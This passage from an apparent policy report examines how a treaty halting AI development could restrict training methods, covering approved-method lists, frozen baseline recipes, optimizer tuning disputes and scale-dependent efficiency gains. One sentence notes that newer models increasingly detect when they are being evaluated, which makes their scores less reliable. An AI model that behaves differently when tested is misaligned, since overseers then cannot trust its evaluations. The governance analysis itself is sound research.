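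The draft partly guards against this kind of improvement by counting a large-scale hyperparameter search as a training run, so a study as big as Khatri and colleagues' would need approval. Smaller searches wouldn't, and anyone could use good settings once they were public. The technical body could list a permitted range for each setting, but the ranges would have to be wide because good values depend on the model and the length of the run.

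Data improvements are even harder to list. The draft counts data curation and data generation as methods, so the technical body could approve a specific filter. A developer could then get a better model by using the same filter with a stricter cutoff, or by mixing in more mathematics and less web text. Scher acknowledges that data improvements may be difficult to define and classify. He suggests limiting how much AI-generated text a data set contains, which models may generate that text, or which subjects the data covers. He also gives the example of a 5% limit on computer code, but its purpose is to keep models from becoming good at AI research.

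Inspectors could enforce such limits without measuring gains, but they would need to know which data the developer really used. Scher cites verification methods that Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed in 2023, but says they need more work. Even with perfect verification, a data set could respect every limit and still be much better than the previous one.

### Adding a method to the list

Many new methods are harmless, and some would make AI safer. A technique that made a model's reasoning easier to inspect would still be illegal above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body listed it. The draft makes exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. These exceptions can allow larger runs or make approval the default, but the draft doesn't clearly exempt the activities from the list.

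The draft also gives no criteria for adding a method. Refusing all additions would be simple but would permanently exclude useful work. The technical body could instead accept anything presented as a safety technique, but even a method developed for safety might make training cheaper. To rule that out, someone would have to train models with and without the method, which requires a baseline recipe.

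The comparison would take less work here than under a rule that measured every experiment. The technical body would test only methods that someone wanted to use at scale, and would need to test each one only once. Noisy results would also be easier to handle, because a method could stay off the list until better evidence showed that its gain was small. As with a frozen baseline, the technical body would have to do the tuning itself.

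### Evaluating models for unexplained gains

Inspectors could also look for forbidden progress by testing finished models, and Scher proposes that third parties do this during a halt. If the agreement freezes compute and methods, capabilities should stop improving, so a model that performs better than expected suggests that someone has used more compute or better methods. These tests could catch improvements from settings, data and combinations of techniques that a code review would miss.

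Article XIII of the draft agreement already lets the technical body require such tests on models from declared training runs. Their main purpose is to find out what capabilities a given amount of compute can produce, so that the technical body can adjust the thresholds. Scher and colleagues add that a new way of prompting could make an old model perform much better. Prompting isn't on the list of restricted training methods, so some unexplained gains would not come from a violation.

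To call a gain unexplained, the evaluators need an expected score for each amount of compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, show how uncertain that expectation would be with current models. They collected the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted the equation

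ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log(c) + δ + ν + ε

where y is the score, c is the training compute, δ depends on the release period and ν on the developer. The last term, ε, is the part of a model's performance that none of the others explains, which is what an evaluator would be looking for.

Among models from ten major developers, one at the 90th percentile of ε used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, even after Mertens and colleagues accounted for the developer and release period. On a test of difficult mathematics, the ratio was 186.

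Their estimates imply that tenfold more compute raises the left side of the equation by 0.79. They also imply that if the expected test score is 50% and the spread is symmetrical, the middle 80% of models would score between about 35% and 65%. The table shows where a model with a more efficient recipe would fall.

| Gain in compute efficiency | Score, if the expected score is 50% | Position in the usual range of 35% to 65% |
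|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 53% | Well inside |
| 3× | 59% | Inside |
| 10× | 69% | Just above |

A single evaluation would therefore miss a 1.5× gain and might only detect one as large as Magic's. If the unexplained differences are independent and follow a bell curve, averaging results from about 50 models would be enough to detect an average gain of 1.5×. That average would help in adjusting compute thresholds, but it wouldn't identify which developer had broken the rules.

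The spread should be narrower under an agreement. Mertens and colleagues compared models with very different data and post-training, while inspectors would know the code, the data and the exact compute. The MIRI Technical Governance Team notes that the usual scaling laws assume fixed algorithms and fixed data quality, and thinks solid predictions might become possible if a halt stopped progress on both. Even then, these laws predict loss, which someone would still have to connect to abilities that matter in the real world. Delphi, for example, accurately forecast the loss of one specified recipe. An evaluator who wanted similar accuracy would have to specify a recipe too, and that recipe would serve as a baseline.

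Scher concludes that a surprising result from these evaluations can "only indicate a need for further investigation", because researchers have no strong basis for predicting a model's capabilities from what went into it. Newer models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, which makes their scores less reliable.

### Combining a list with a measured baseline

None of these sources proposes using a list and a baseline together, so the following arrangement is an inference from the weaknesses of each method. Inspectors would use the list to decide whether a run above 10^22 FLOP could go ahead. The technical body would keep a frozen recipe for questions it can't answer with the list.

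One such question is whether to add a new method. The technical body would test it on the frozen recipe and on the best known combination of listed methods, because some methods only help alongside others. It could add the method if both gains were below a low limit, such as 1.1×. As with an updated baseline, the total gain would need a ceiling to keep small additions from compounding into a large one.

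The technical body would also use the frozen recipe to measure how far developers had progressed without new methods. Every year or so, it would look for the best settings, data and combination of listed methods, compare the resulting recipe with the frozen one, and lower the compute thresholds in proportion to the improvement. Evaluators would get their expected scores from the updated recipe, and if a model scored much higher, they would have reason to examine its developer's code and data.

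Measurement errors would do less damage under this arrangement than if every experiment were judged by its gain. An error might delay a useful method or set a threshold slightly too high, but it wouldn't make a finished experiment illegal. For research on small clusters, Article VIII would still need a numerical limit on gains and a baseline to measure them from. The frozen recipe could serve as that baseline, with a higher limit, such as 1.5×, so that only clear cases counted as violations.

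## How much a badly tuned baseline inflates gains

A limit on measured gains works as intended only if both recipes in the comparison run at good settings. In published comparisons, it is often unclear whether they do. *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, notes that studies differ in model size, data, batch size and tuning effort, which makes it hard to tell a better optimizer from a better-tuned baseline. Optimizers are still the best place to study the problem because researchers have tested so many of them against the same baseline, AdamW.

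### What careful tuning does to claimed speedups

Wen and colleagues list ten optimizers with published speedups over AdamW. The claimed speedup is 2× for eight of them, 3× for one and 1.4× for one. The illustrative limit of 1.5× would rule out nine of the ten.

Several of the earlier papers had copied their AdamW settings from the 2020 GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues changed only the recipe's peak learning rate, which was 0.0006, and trained a model with about 100 million parameters up to twice as fast. A researcher who kept the old rate for the baseline and chose a better one for a new optimizer could have reported a 2× gain even if the new optimizer was no better than AdamW.

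For a fairer test, the researchers tuned AdamW and ten rival optimizers to the same standard. Nesterov AdamW, Mars and Cautious reduce the noise in AdamW's adjustments. Lion and Adam-mini save memory. Muon, Scion, Kron and Soap adjust whole matrices of parameters, and Sophia estimates the curvature of the loss. The researchers used the four model sizes behind the Llama-style AdamW recipe, from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

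Wen and colleagues started tuning from settings close to those in each optimizer's original paper. For AdamW, they tuned eight settings, including the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and length of the warmup (the period at the start of a run when the learning rate rises). They changed one setting at a time and kept a new value only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. In one AdamW example, doubling the warmup lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263.

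Small differences in loss like that one correspond to large differences in compute. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that loss may fall only as compute to the power −0.05. At that rate, a recipe with a 2% lower loss has a gain of (1/0.98)^20, or 1.5×, equal to the illustrative limit. The two changes in the AdamW example would give a gain of roughly 1.2×.

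To calculate speedups, Wen and colleagues fitted a curve for AdamW's loss at each model size:

L(D) = α·D^(−B) + β

where D is the number of training tokens and α, B and β are fitted constants. They used the curve to calculate each rival's gain in tokens. For a fixed model size, this equals the compute-equivalent gain, apart from the optimizer's own arithmetic.

When AdamW was properly tuned, no rival optimizer achieved more than a 1.4× speedup over it. Muon and Soap reached about 1.3× on the smallest models but only about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. On standard tests, the largest models trained with Muon did no better than those trained with AdamW, averaging 66.98 against 67.15. A 1.5× limit would therefore allow all ten rivals, although most of the published claims are above that limit.

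Two optimizers may need different settings for a fair comparison. Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, while AdamW needs about 0.1, so any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage. Even a tuned baseline can be weak if something else in the setup is wrong. Sophia's inventors had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made an unusually low rate look best. With shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below half a billion parameters.

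### The arithmetic of poor tuning

Suppose poor tuning makes the baseline use b times as much compute as it needs to reach the target loss, and makes the new method use n times as much as it needs. Then

measured gain = true gain × b / n

The table applies this formula to some invented cases, with the limit at 1.5×.

| True gain | Baseline's excess compute (b) | New method's excess compute (n) | Measured gain | Result |
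|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 1 | 1 | 1.1× | Allowed |
| 1.1× | 2 | 1 | 2.2× | Restricted |
| 1.1× | 2 | 2 | 1.1× | Allowed |
| 2× | 1 | 1.4 | 1.43× | Allowed |

The second case multiplies two of Wen and colleagues' results, the 2× from correcting the GPT-3 learning rate and the 1.1× true gain of the best optimizers at 1.2 billion parameters. The product, 2.2×, is only an illustration because the results come from models of different sizes. Even with a less badly tuned baseline, an optimizer with a true gain of 1.1× exceeds the 1.5× limit once b is more than 1.5 / 1.1, or about 1.36.

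In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) compared ordinary Muon with a variant that weakens the weight decay as the learning rate falls. The variant's gain was 1.52× when both methods used the same settings, but 1.03× after Xin tuned both. The formula implies that b / n was about 1.48 at the shared settings, which were poor for both methods but worse for the baseline. The best product of learning rate and weight decay was 26% of the shared value for the variant and 19% for ordinary Muon.

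Xin's result comes from models with only 1.9 million active parameters, trained on a single older chip, so the exact numbers may not apply to larger models. The remaining advantage seems real, since the variant did better with all four random seeds. A regulator who relied on the first comparison would have banned a method that saves about 3% of the compute.

### Why two careful benchmarks disagree

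Two teams can tune optimizers thoroughly and still disagree about which is best. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained about 2,900 models using roughly 30,000 hours of chip time. In their largest dense models, with 720 million parameters, AdEMAMix and Mars clearly performed best. Wen and colleagues did not test AdEMAMix, but in their experiments Muon clearly beat Mars.

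Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size. Semenov and colleagues tuned most extensively on small models with batches of about 20,000 or 130,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000. Small batches give noisy estimates of how to adjust the parameters. Mars and AdEMAMix average out some of this noise, so they help more when batches are small.

The difference in batch size probably reflects the hardware. Semenov and colleagues seem to have used one to eight H100s for most experiments, while Wen and colleagues had the equivalent of about twelve and needed large batches to use them fully. The draft agreement's 16 unmonitored H100s are closer to Wen and colleagues' setup, but a researcher with a single chip might get Semenov and colleagues' ranking.

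Semenov and colleagues trained their 720-million-parameter models with batches of a million tokens, so batch size can't explain that ranking by itself. Learning rates also differed. Wen and colleagues generally found that rates between 0.004 and 0.008 worked best for models with 520 million parameters. Semenov and colleagues used rates of 0.001 to 0.002, carried over from smaller models and, for some optimizers, not retuned. Wen and colleagues also tuned Muon's learning rate separately for the embedding layers, which turn tokens into numbers.

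The two teams also sometimes meant different things by "Muon". Semenov and colleagues tested both the original version and a later one that applies weight decay to all parameters, and the later version was much better at every size they compared.

This explanation comes from one side of the disagreement, but some newer evidence supports it. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, retuned five optimizers at each of several batch sizes, always training on about 1.7 billion tokens. Soap was best from 128,000 to 1 million tokens per batch, but at 2 million it fell to third, behind Shampoo, the older optimizer it is based on. The ranking can therefore change with batch size even when every optimizer is fully retuned. The study didn't test the explanation directly, because it left out Mars and AdEMAMix, and it shares an author with Wen and colleagues' benchmark.

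Fixing one batch size for all methods would favor some over others. It would be better for a regulator to let the tuning procedure choose a batch size for each method within a specified range.

### Newer and larger comparisons

Later studies agree that Muon beats AdamW for a given amount of data, but disagree about the size of the gain. Liu and colleagues, who helped popularize Muon in 2025, reported a 2× gain for models with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues found about 1.4× for models with 0.19 to 1.4 billion. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction of Weight Vectors* (2026) reports 1.55× for Muon and 2.01× for a new variant.

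*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) cites public records from the version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps. In those records, a single AdamW run needed 5,625 steps and a tuned Muon run needed 3,325.

| Comparison | Muon's gain over AdamW | Result under a 1.5× limit |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 2× | Restricted |
| NanoGPT speedrun, counted in steps | 1.69× | Restricted |
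| *Improving Neural Network Training* | 1.55× | Restricted |
| Qiu and colleagues | 1.4× | Allowed |
| Wen and colleagues, largest models | 1.1× | Allowed |

Tuning explains only part of this spread, because the studies also used different models and data. Error bars would not settle which figure to trust. The 1.55× estimate has a 95% interval of 1.49× to 1.63×, computed by repeatedly resampling the training runs. This interval shows how much the estimate depends on the particular runs, but it would not reveal the problem if AdamW was badly tuned in all of them.

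Qiu and colleagues dispute that Muon's advantage shrinks in larger models. They tuned each optimizer on a small model, then adjusted the learning rate and weight decay for larger models using rules derived from theory, and the gain stayed near 1.4×. When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that works well for AdamW, the gain at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1×. By the formula above, Muon needed at least 1.27 times as much compute with the AdamW rule as with the rules derived from theory.

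This doesn't prove that Wen and colleagues under-tuned Muon. They chose its settings with their fitted formulas, but at 1.2 billion parameters they checked such a formula directly only for AdamW. Their follow-up again measured a gain of about 1.1× for Muon at that size. Muon Hyperball, a new variant that fixes the size of each weight matrix as AdamH does, gained 1.2× to 1.3×. *Puro-2B* (2026) tested the same variant on models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and found a gain of 1.19× over ordinary Muon.

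The largest comparison is Nvidia's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026). It covers two mixture-of-experts models, one with 72 billion parameters trained on 1 trillion tokens and one with 30 billion trained on 3 trillion. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW on both, but test scores were more mixed. With Muon, the larger model averaged higher than with AdamW in coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower in mathematics (80.8 against 84.0).

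Wen and colleagues' formulas predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Nvidia's results suggest that this was too pessimistic, although the models and the amounts of data are different. The size of the gain is unclear because Khona and colleagues reported losses and test scores rather than a compute-equivalent gain. They also didn't tune each optimizer separately, but set Muon's learning rate so that its adjustments were about the same size as AdamW's. Qiu and colleagues consider this rule incorrect, and if they are right, a better-tuned Muon would have done even better.

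### Speedups over unoptimized code

AI developers now report much larger speedups when they test whether their models can do AI research. One of Anthropic's internal test suites includes a task called "LLM training". In this kind of task, an AI agent receives unoptimized code for training a small model and tries to make it run faster. According to Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5*, which summarizes Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5 achieved a 69.61× speedup.

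The agent's 69.61× speedup is 46 times the illustrative limit, but it is weak evidence that the agent discovered anything. Suppose a good engineer could make the same starting code 50 times as fast with well-known techniques. The agent would then have contributed 69.61 / 50, or about 1.4×. The 50× is invented, and the 1.4× depends entirely on it. Much of the speedup might also come from using the chip more efficiently. The number of FLOP would then hardly change, and the compute-equivalent gain could be close to 1×.

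A test on ordinary software shows how much the starting code matters. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents optimize programs in stages, starting from portable code, which runs on many kinds of computer but is not written to be fast on any of them. Their correct solutions had a median speedup of 3.71× and a maximum of 215×. The speedup needed to pass a stage depends on how much faster a reference solution is than the starting code, and ranges from 1.2× for one stage of a molecular simulation program to 37.6× for a signal-decoding stage in mobile-network software.

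A research regulator could use the same method by giving an agent the tuned official baseline recipe, or by dividing the agent's speedup by that of a good existing solution. The raw figures are still useful for tracking how quickly agents improve at a fixed task, but they can't show that an agent has exceeded a limit on research gains.

### How a restriction reverses the incentives

An author who wants to publish a new optimizer has good reason to spend weeks tuning it and to copy the baseline's settings from an earlier paper. This isn't necessarily dishonest, but it raises b and lowers n, so published gains tend to be too high.

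A 1.5× limit reverses this incentive. The researcher could lower the measured gain by tuning the baseline thoroughly, which makes the measurement more accurate, or by under-tuning the new method. In the last row of the invented cases above, under-tuning makes a method with a true gain of 2× measure as 1.43×. The regulator would see a carefully tuned baseline and might not notice that the new method was tuned less carefully.

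A developer could easily excuse under-tuning as an honest mistake. For example, scaling Muon's settings by AdamW's rule could reduce a 1.4× gain to less than 1.1×. Qiu and colleagues say several large studies of Muon have used unsuitable scaling rules, presumably in good faith.

Running too few trials also makes new methods look worse. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 combinations of settings for each optimizer on small language and vision models. They then calculated how much worse the average validation loss over a run would be if a researcher had tried only some of those combinations.

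| Combinations tried | AdamW's loss above its best | Muon's loss above its best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

With one trial, Muon loses nearly twice as much as AdamW. The same number of trials therefore doesn't tune both recipes equally well, at least for these ranges of settings. Giving each recipe only one or two trials would usually make the newer method look less effective than it is.

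A developer could also stop the comparison early. Muon Hyperball starts slightly behind ordinary Muon and overtakes it only as the learning rate falls near the end of training. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers can change several times during this phase. They recommend comparing only finished runs, and a regulator should require this too.

If the rule measured time instead of FLOP, a slow implementation would work just as well. Akhtar and colleagues used the standard version of Muon, which processed language data less than half as fast as AdamW, so AdamW was better for a given amount of time even though Muon was better for a given amount of data. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes a milder effect in diffusion models with up to 15 billion parameters, where Muon reached a lower final loss but AdamW got to intermediate losses sooner.

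### Who should tune each recipe

If a recipe reaches a certain loss with 10^20 FLOP, it needs no more than that, and anyone can confirm this by repeating the run. A disappointing run is much weaker evidence of what a recipe needs, because better settings might exist. Whoever wants a recipe to do well should therefore be the one to tune it.

In published research, the inventor should tune the new method, and someone with no stake in it should tune the baseline. Under a restriction, however, the developer should be free to improve the baseline's settings, while the inspectors tune the new method. The developer has a reason to prevent a weak baseline because it leads to bans on harmless research, and the inspectors want to avoid under-tuning the new method because that lets a dangerous improvement through.

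The developer should be allowed to change only the baseline's settings, since adding techniques would make it a different recipe. If the developer finds better settings, the regulator should repeat the run and then adopt them for everyone. The regulator would also have to lower the compute thresholds to match.

Both sides would choose the best of many runs, and the best run's result is partly due to luck. If the compute needed varies by 3% between identical runs, as the amount of data did in MLCommons' records for Llama, the luckiest of 25 runs would look about 6% better than average. That could matter for a 1.1× limit, but rarely for a 1.5× limit. Rerunning the winning settings with new random seeds removes most of this error.

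The inspectors have the harder job, because the developer knows the new method better and has no reason to reveal its best settings. They could start by doubling and halving the learning rate and the weight decay, as Qiu and colleagues did to check their own results. If any of these four runs has a clearly lower loss, the method was not properly tuned. At 10^20 FLOP per run, the check would take about seven hours on 16 H100s at their theoretical top speed, but training usually reaches only a third to a half of that speed, so most of a day is more realistic. The check can't rule out much better settings further away, so a result near the limit would still need a full search.

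That search should use the same model size as the disputed run. Xin used the best settings from two small models to predict those for a third with 15 million active parameters, and the predictions were too high by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. The resulting increase in loss was more than a quarter of the new method's real advantage at that size.

Two rival governments would each have a good reason to search hard for settings that make the other's new methods look effective. But laboratories would not want a foreign inspector to see those methods. If a recipe is secret, the software on the secured cluster would have to run the search automatically. The developer would need to list the numbers the software may change, and inspectors would have to make sure the list included everything that matters.

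## How measured gains change with the reference model and the scale

Even when a method and the baseline are both perfectly tuned, the method's gain depends on the size of the run and on what else is in the recipe. The share of compute it saves can rise or fall as runs get larger, and Muon's fell in some of the optimizer tests. The most detailed study of both effects is by Gundlach and colleagues, who tried to work out which inventions made language models more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They revised their figures in November 2026, and many accounts still cite the older ones.

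Their oldest reference point is the LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading type of language model before the transformer arrived in 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size memory. In a transformer, each token can draw directly on all earlier tokens, and a chip can process the tokens of a training text in parallel.

Gundlach and colleagues ran two kinds of experiment. In one, they took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced a single component with its older counterpart, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. In the other, they trained families of models at increasing sizes (the transformers ranged from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters) and fitted a curve to the best loss at each amount of compute. They searched for good learning rates separately for each family.

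### Separate gains don't multiply

Moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, gave the modern transformer a gain of 1.87×. A newer way of encoding the position of each token gave 1.44×, a newer activation function gave 1.17×, and the learning-rate schedule gave less than 1.05×.

Gundlach and colleagues then built a "retro" transformer with the older version of all four. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern recipe should be 3.55× as efficient as the retro one, but the measured gain was only 1.33×. When they started from the LSTM instead, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain was 7.9×.

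They suggest that removing one component from a modern recipe exaggerates what that component contributed, because the other parts of the recipe no longer fit. In the same way, a Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T.

Under the illustrative limit of 1.5×, the predicted gain of 3.55× would be illegal and the measured gain of 1.33× would be legal. However, the measured gain depends on the method. The 1.33× figure comes from the fitted curves, but when Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from individual training runs, the modern transformer was 2.7× as efficient as the retro one. A rule would have to specify which method to use.

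### An advantage that grows with compute

At a loss of 5.3, the modern transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9×. At a stricter loss of 4.4, it was 29×. The fitted curves show why:

Modern transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 · C^(−0.067)

C is the training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. The exponents set how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute grows. If they were equal, the transformer's gain over the LSTM would be the same at every scale, which Ho's essay for Epoch AI describes as a parallel shift of the curve, as opposed to a change in its slope. Because the exponents differ, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its gain by 10^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about 2.4.

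The retro transformer's exponent is 0.089, so close to the modern one that Gundlach and colleagues treat the four newer components as giving the same gain at every scale. That is reasonable for a history of the field, but even this small difference could matter for a legal limit. Taken at face value, it would multiply the modern recipe's gain over the retro one by 1.5 between 10^20 and 10^24 FLOP.

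Two changes in their reconstruction clearly depend on scale: the move from LSTMs to transformers and from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla scaling rule. Together they account for 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply. If the total were 10,000×, for example, these two changes would contribute about 3,300× and everything else about 3×.

### Improving by 63% a year, or not at all

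Suppose developers use one mixture-of-experts transformer recipe and never change it. Each year they train a new model with more compute, in line with the growth of the largest training runs. Gundlach and colleagues ask how fast the methods behind these models appear to improve.

The table assumes that a mixture-of-experts model needs half the compute of a dense transformer at any scale. Every model in the series therefore has a gain of 2× over dense transformers, and the yearly growth is 0%. An LSTM falls further behind as the runs get larger, so the gain over LSTMs starts at an invented 1,000× and rises by about 63% a year.

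| Year | Gain over a dense transformer | Gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 1,000× |
| 2 | 2× | 1,630× |
| 3 | 2× | 2,660× |
| 4 | 2× | 4,330× |

A regulator who used the LSTM as the frozen baseline and allowed total gains to grow by 1.5× a year would find a violation every year, even if nobody invented anything. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, applies the same reasoning to estimates of past progress. If developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only scaled them up, the usual statistical method could still have shown a further tenfold improvement by 2025.

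The 0% depends on the assumption of a constant 2×, which Gundlach and colleagues took from earlier studies rather than their own experiments. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense ones grows with compute. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026), from the research group Forethought, cites that paper's estimate of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another paper's estimate of 20× at 10^20. However, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) describes conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in the scaling law and leaves the exponents unchanged. If the advantage does grow, the series would show some progress against dense transformers too, but the result would still depend on the reference because measured gains would grow much faster against LSTMs.

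Estimates based on finished models have a similar problem. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined scores from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and modeled capability as k · log(compute) + b, where k measures how much extra compute helps and b rises with better methods. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. With the slope from Llama 2, the compute needed for a given capability falls 4× a year; with the slope from Llama 3.1, it falls 20×. They acknowledge that better methods could also change k, in which case the savings might come faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they assume that methods don't affect k because there isn't enough data to check.

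### The scaling rule belongs to the baseline

The Kaplan and Chinchilla rules both divide a compute budget between the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Gundlach and colleagues write the Kaplan rule as

N = 3.6×10^(−6) · C^0.73 and D = 4.6×10^4 · C^0.27

With 10^23 FLOP, this gives a model with about 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula they use would spend the same compute on about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens. (Its constants favor even more text per parameter than the usual rule of 20.)

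To find the gain, they assume that the loss follows DeepMind's published formula:

L(N, D) = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

They calculate the loss from the Kaplan values of N and D, then find the least compute that would reach that loss with the best split between N and D. The table shows the results of their method for a range of budgets.

| Compute under the Kaplan rule (FLOP) | Gain from switching to Chinchilla | Result under a 1.5× limit |
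|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1.1× | Allowed |
| 10^19 | 1.0× | Allowed |
| 10^20 | 1.2× | Allowed |
| 10^21 | 1.8× | Restricted |
| 10^22 | 3.4× | Restricted |
| 10^23 | 7.3× | Restricted |
| 10^24 | 18× | Restricted |

A regulator who tested this change at 10^20 FLOP would have approved it, and the largest runs under the draft agreement would have become 18 times as efficient. Extrapolating from the three smallest budgets wouldn't have helped much, because a straight line through the gains at 10^18 and 10^20 on a logarithmic graph reaches only about 1.6× at 10^24. One more measurement at 10^21 would have revealed the problem.

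Researchers missed the error for two years for similar reasons. According to studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite, Kaplan's team used models that were too small, left some parameters out of the count, and kept the warmup length constant. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* adds that the error made little difference until training runs became huge, and that finding it took several expensive runs.

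The best ratio of training tokens to parameters also depends on the architecture. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compared five transformer designs, some of which reuse the same layers several times. The best ratio ranged from 5.3 tokens per parameter for the plain design to 6.4 for one that passes through its layers twice. An official rule that forced every model to use 20 tokens per parameter would therefore have handicapped all five in this setup. The baseline needs its own scaling rule, and inspectors should be able to choose a different one for the new method. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) argues that a valid comparison must state how data, compute and training time grow together.

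### The same changes at two model sizes

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) examined whether limits on chips would stop AI progress. They distinguished compute-independent advances, which help at every scale, from compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs. To test the distinction, they added techniques to GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters and trained each for 50,000 steps.

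| Technique | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, plus FlashAttention (faster software for the same calculation) | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention (shares part of the calculation to save memory) | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention (each token draws on only some earlier tokens) | 0.52× | 0.96× |

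Sanderson and colleagues classify layer normalization and rotary encoding as compute-independent because each helps at both model sizes. But under a 1.5× limit, each would be prohibited in the smaller model and allowed in the larger one. The combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size.

By contrast, multi-query and sparse attention made the small model less efficient but had almost no effect on the efficiency of the larger one. A regulator who tested them only at 50 million parameters would have no reason to test them in larger models, even if they helped at 10 billion.

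This is weak evidence, because two model sizes can't establish a trend and the runs stopped long before the models had finished learning. The results for the larger model are also inconsistent. Sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418, compared with 3.542 for the baseline. By Sanderson and colleagues' definition, sparse attention should therefore have had a gain above 1×, not 0.96×. The decline in the gains from layer normalization and rotary encoding doesn't have this problem.

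### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100 chips. Ho notes that they trained models with between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and LSTMs with less than 10^17, then projected the results to 10^23. He calls the result suggestive but not conclusive, partly because the difference in slope could change at larger scales.

The projection is very sensitive to that slope. Gundlach and colleagues' central estimate is a total gain of 3,360× by 2023. When they made the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP as measured, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Their finding that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain is more robust, since it held in every case.

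Better settings for the LSTM could narrow the gap. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. The standard LSTM recipe included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. When they removed it, one model's loss fell from 6.5 to 5.9. They left out improved LSTMs developed after 2018, and they concede that ideal settings could shrink the measured gains or even change how the gains scale.

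An official baseline would be a recent transformer, so a regulator would rarely see slopes that differ this much. But it would face the same difficulty with any unfamiliar architecture, because nobody would yet know how to scale it well.

### Scale-dependent gains under a compute cap

If much of past progress came from using the same methods in larger runs, a cap on compute would also slow progress in methods. Forethought draws this conclusion about the draft agreement specifically. Using the older version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, it calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months while training runs grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The draft's assumption of 3× a year would therefore be too high if no run could exceed 10^24 FLOP, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

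Ho cautions that models improved during the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. The 13-month figure also includes the very large one-time gain from the transformer, so we can infer little from it about how many discoveries of that size remain.

Inspectors only need to know a method's gain up to the cap of 10^24 FLOP, because no one can legally use a method that helps only above it.

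### A curve instead of a single run

Given these results, the baseline should be a curve showing the recipe's best loss over a range of compute budgets, rather than one score from one model. The new method should be measured over the same range.

*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version of this for architecture research, a public platform where researchers propose new designs and test them against two baselines. The baselines are based on the open models Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3, and each is a "ladder" of models trained at 10^18, 3×10^18, 10^19, 3×10^19 and 10^20 FLOP. The new design and the baseline use the same data and tokenizer, and the loss is an average over eleven kinds of text.

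The platform offers three levels of testing, each using more compute than the last. The first trains one model at each budget with the baseline's best settings. The second tries four to six model sizes per budget, so the new design can have its own scaling rule. The third also searches for the best learning rate and batch size at each model size, for example over a grid of 16 combinations. Wang and colleagues recommend the lower levels when a design resembles its baseline. Under a research limit, that choice would need more care because borrowed settings could leave the new method under-tuned.

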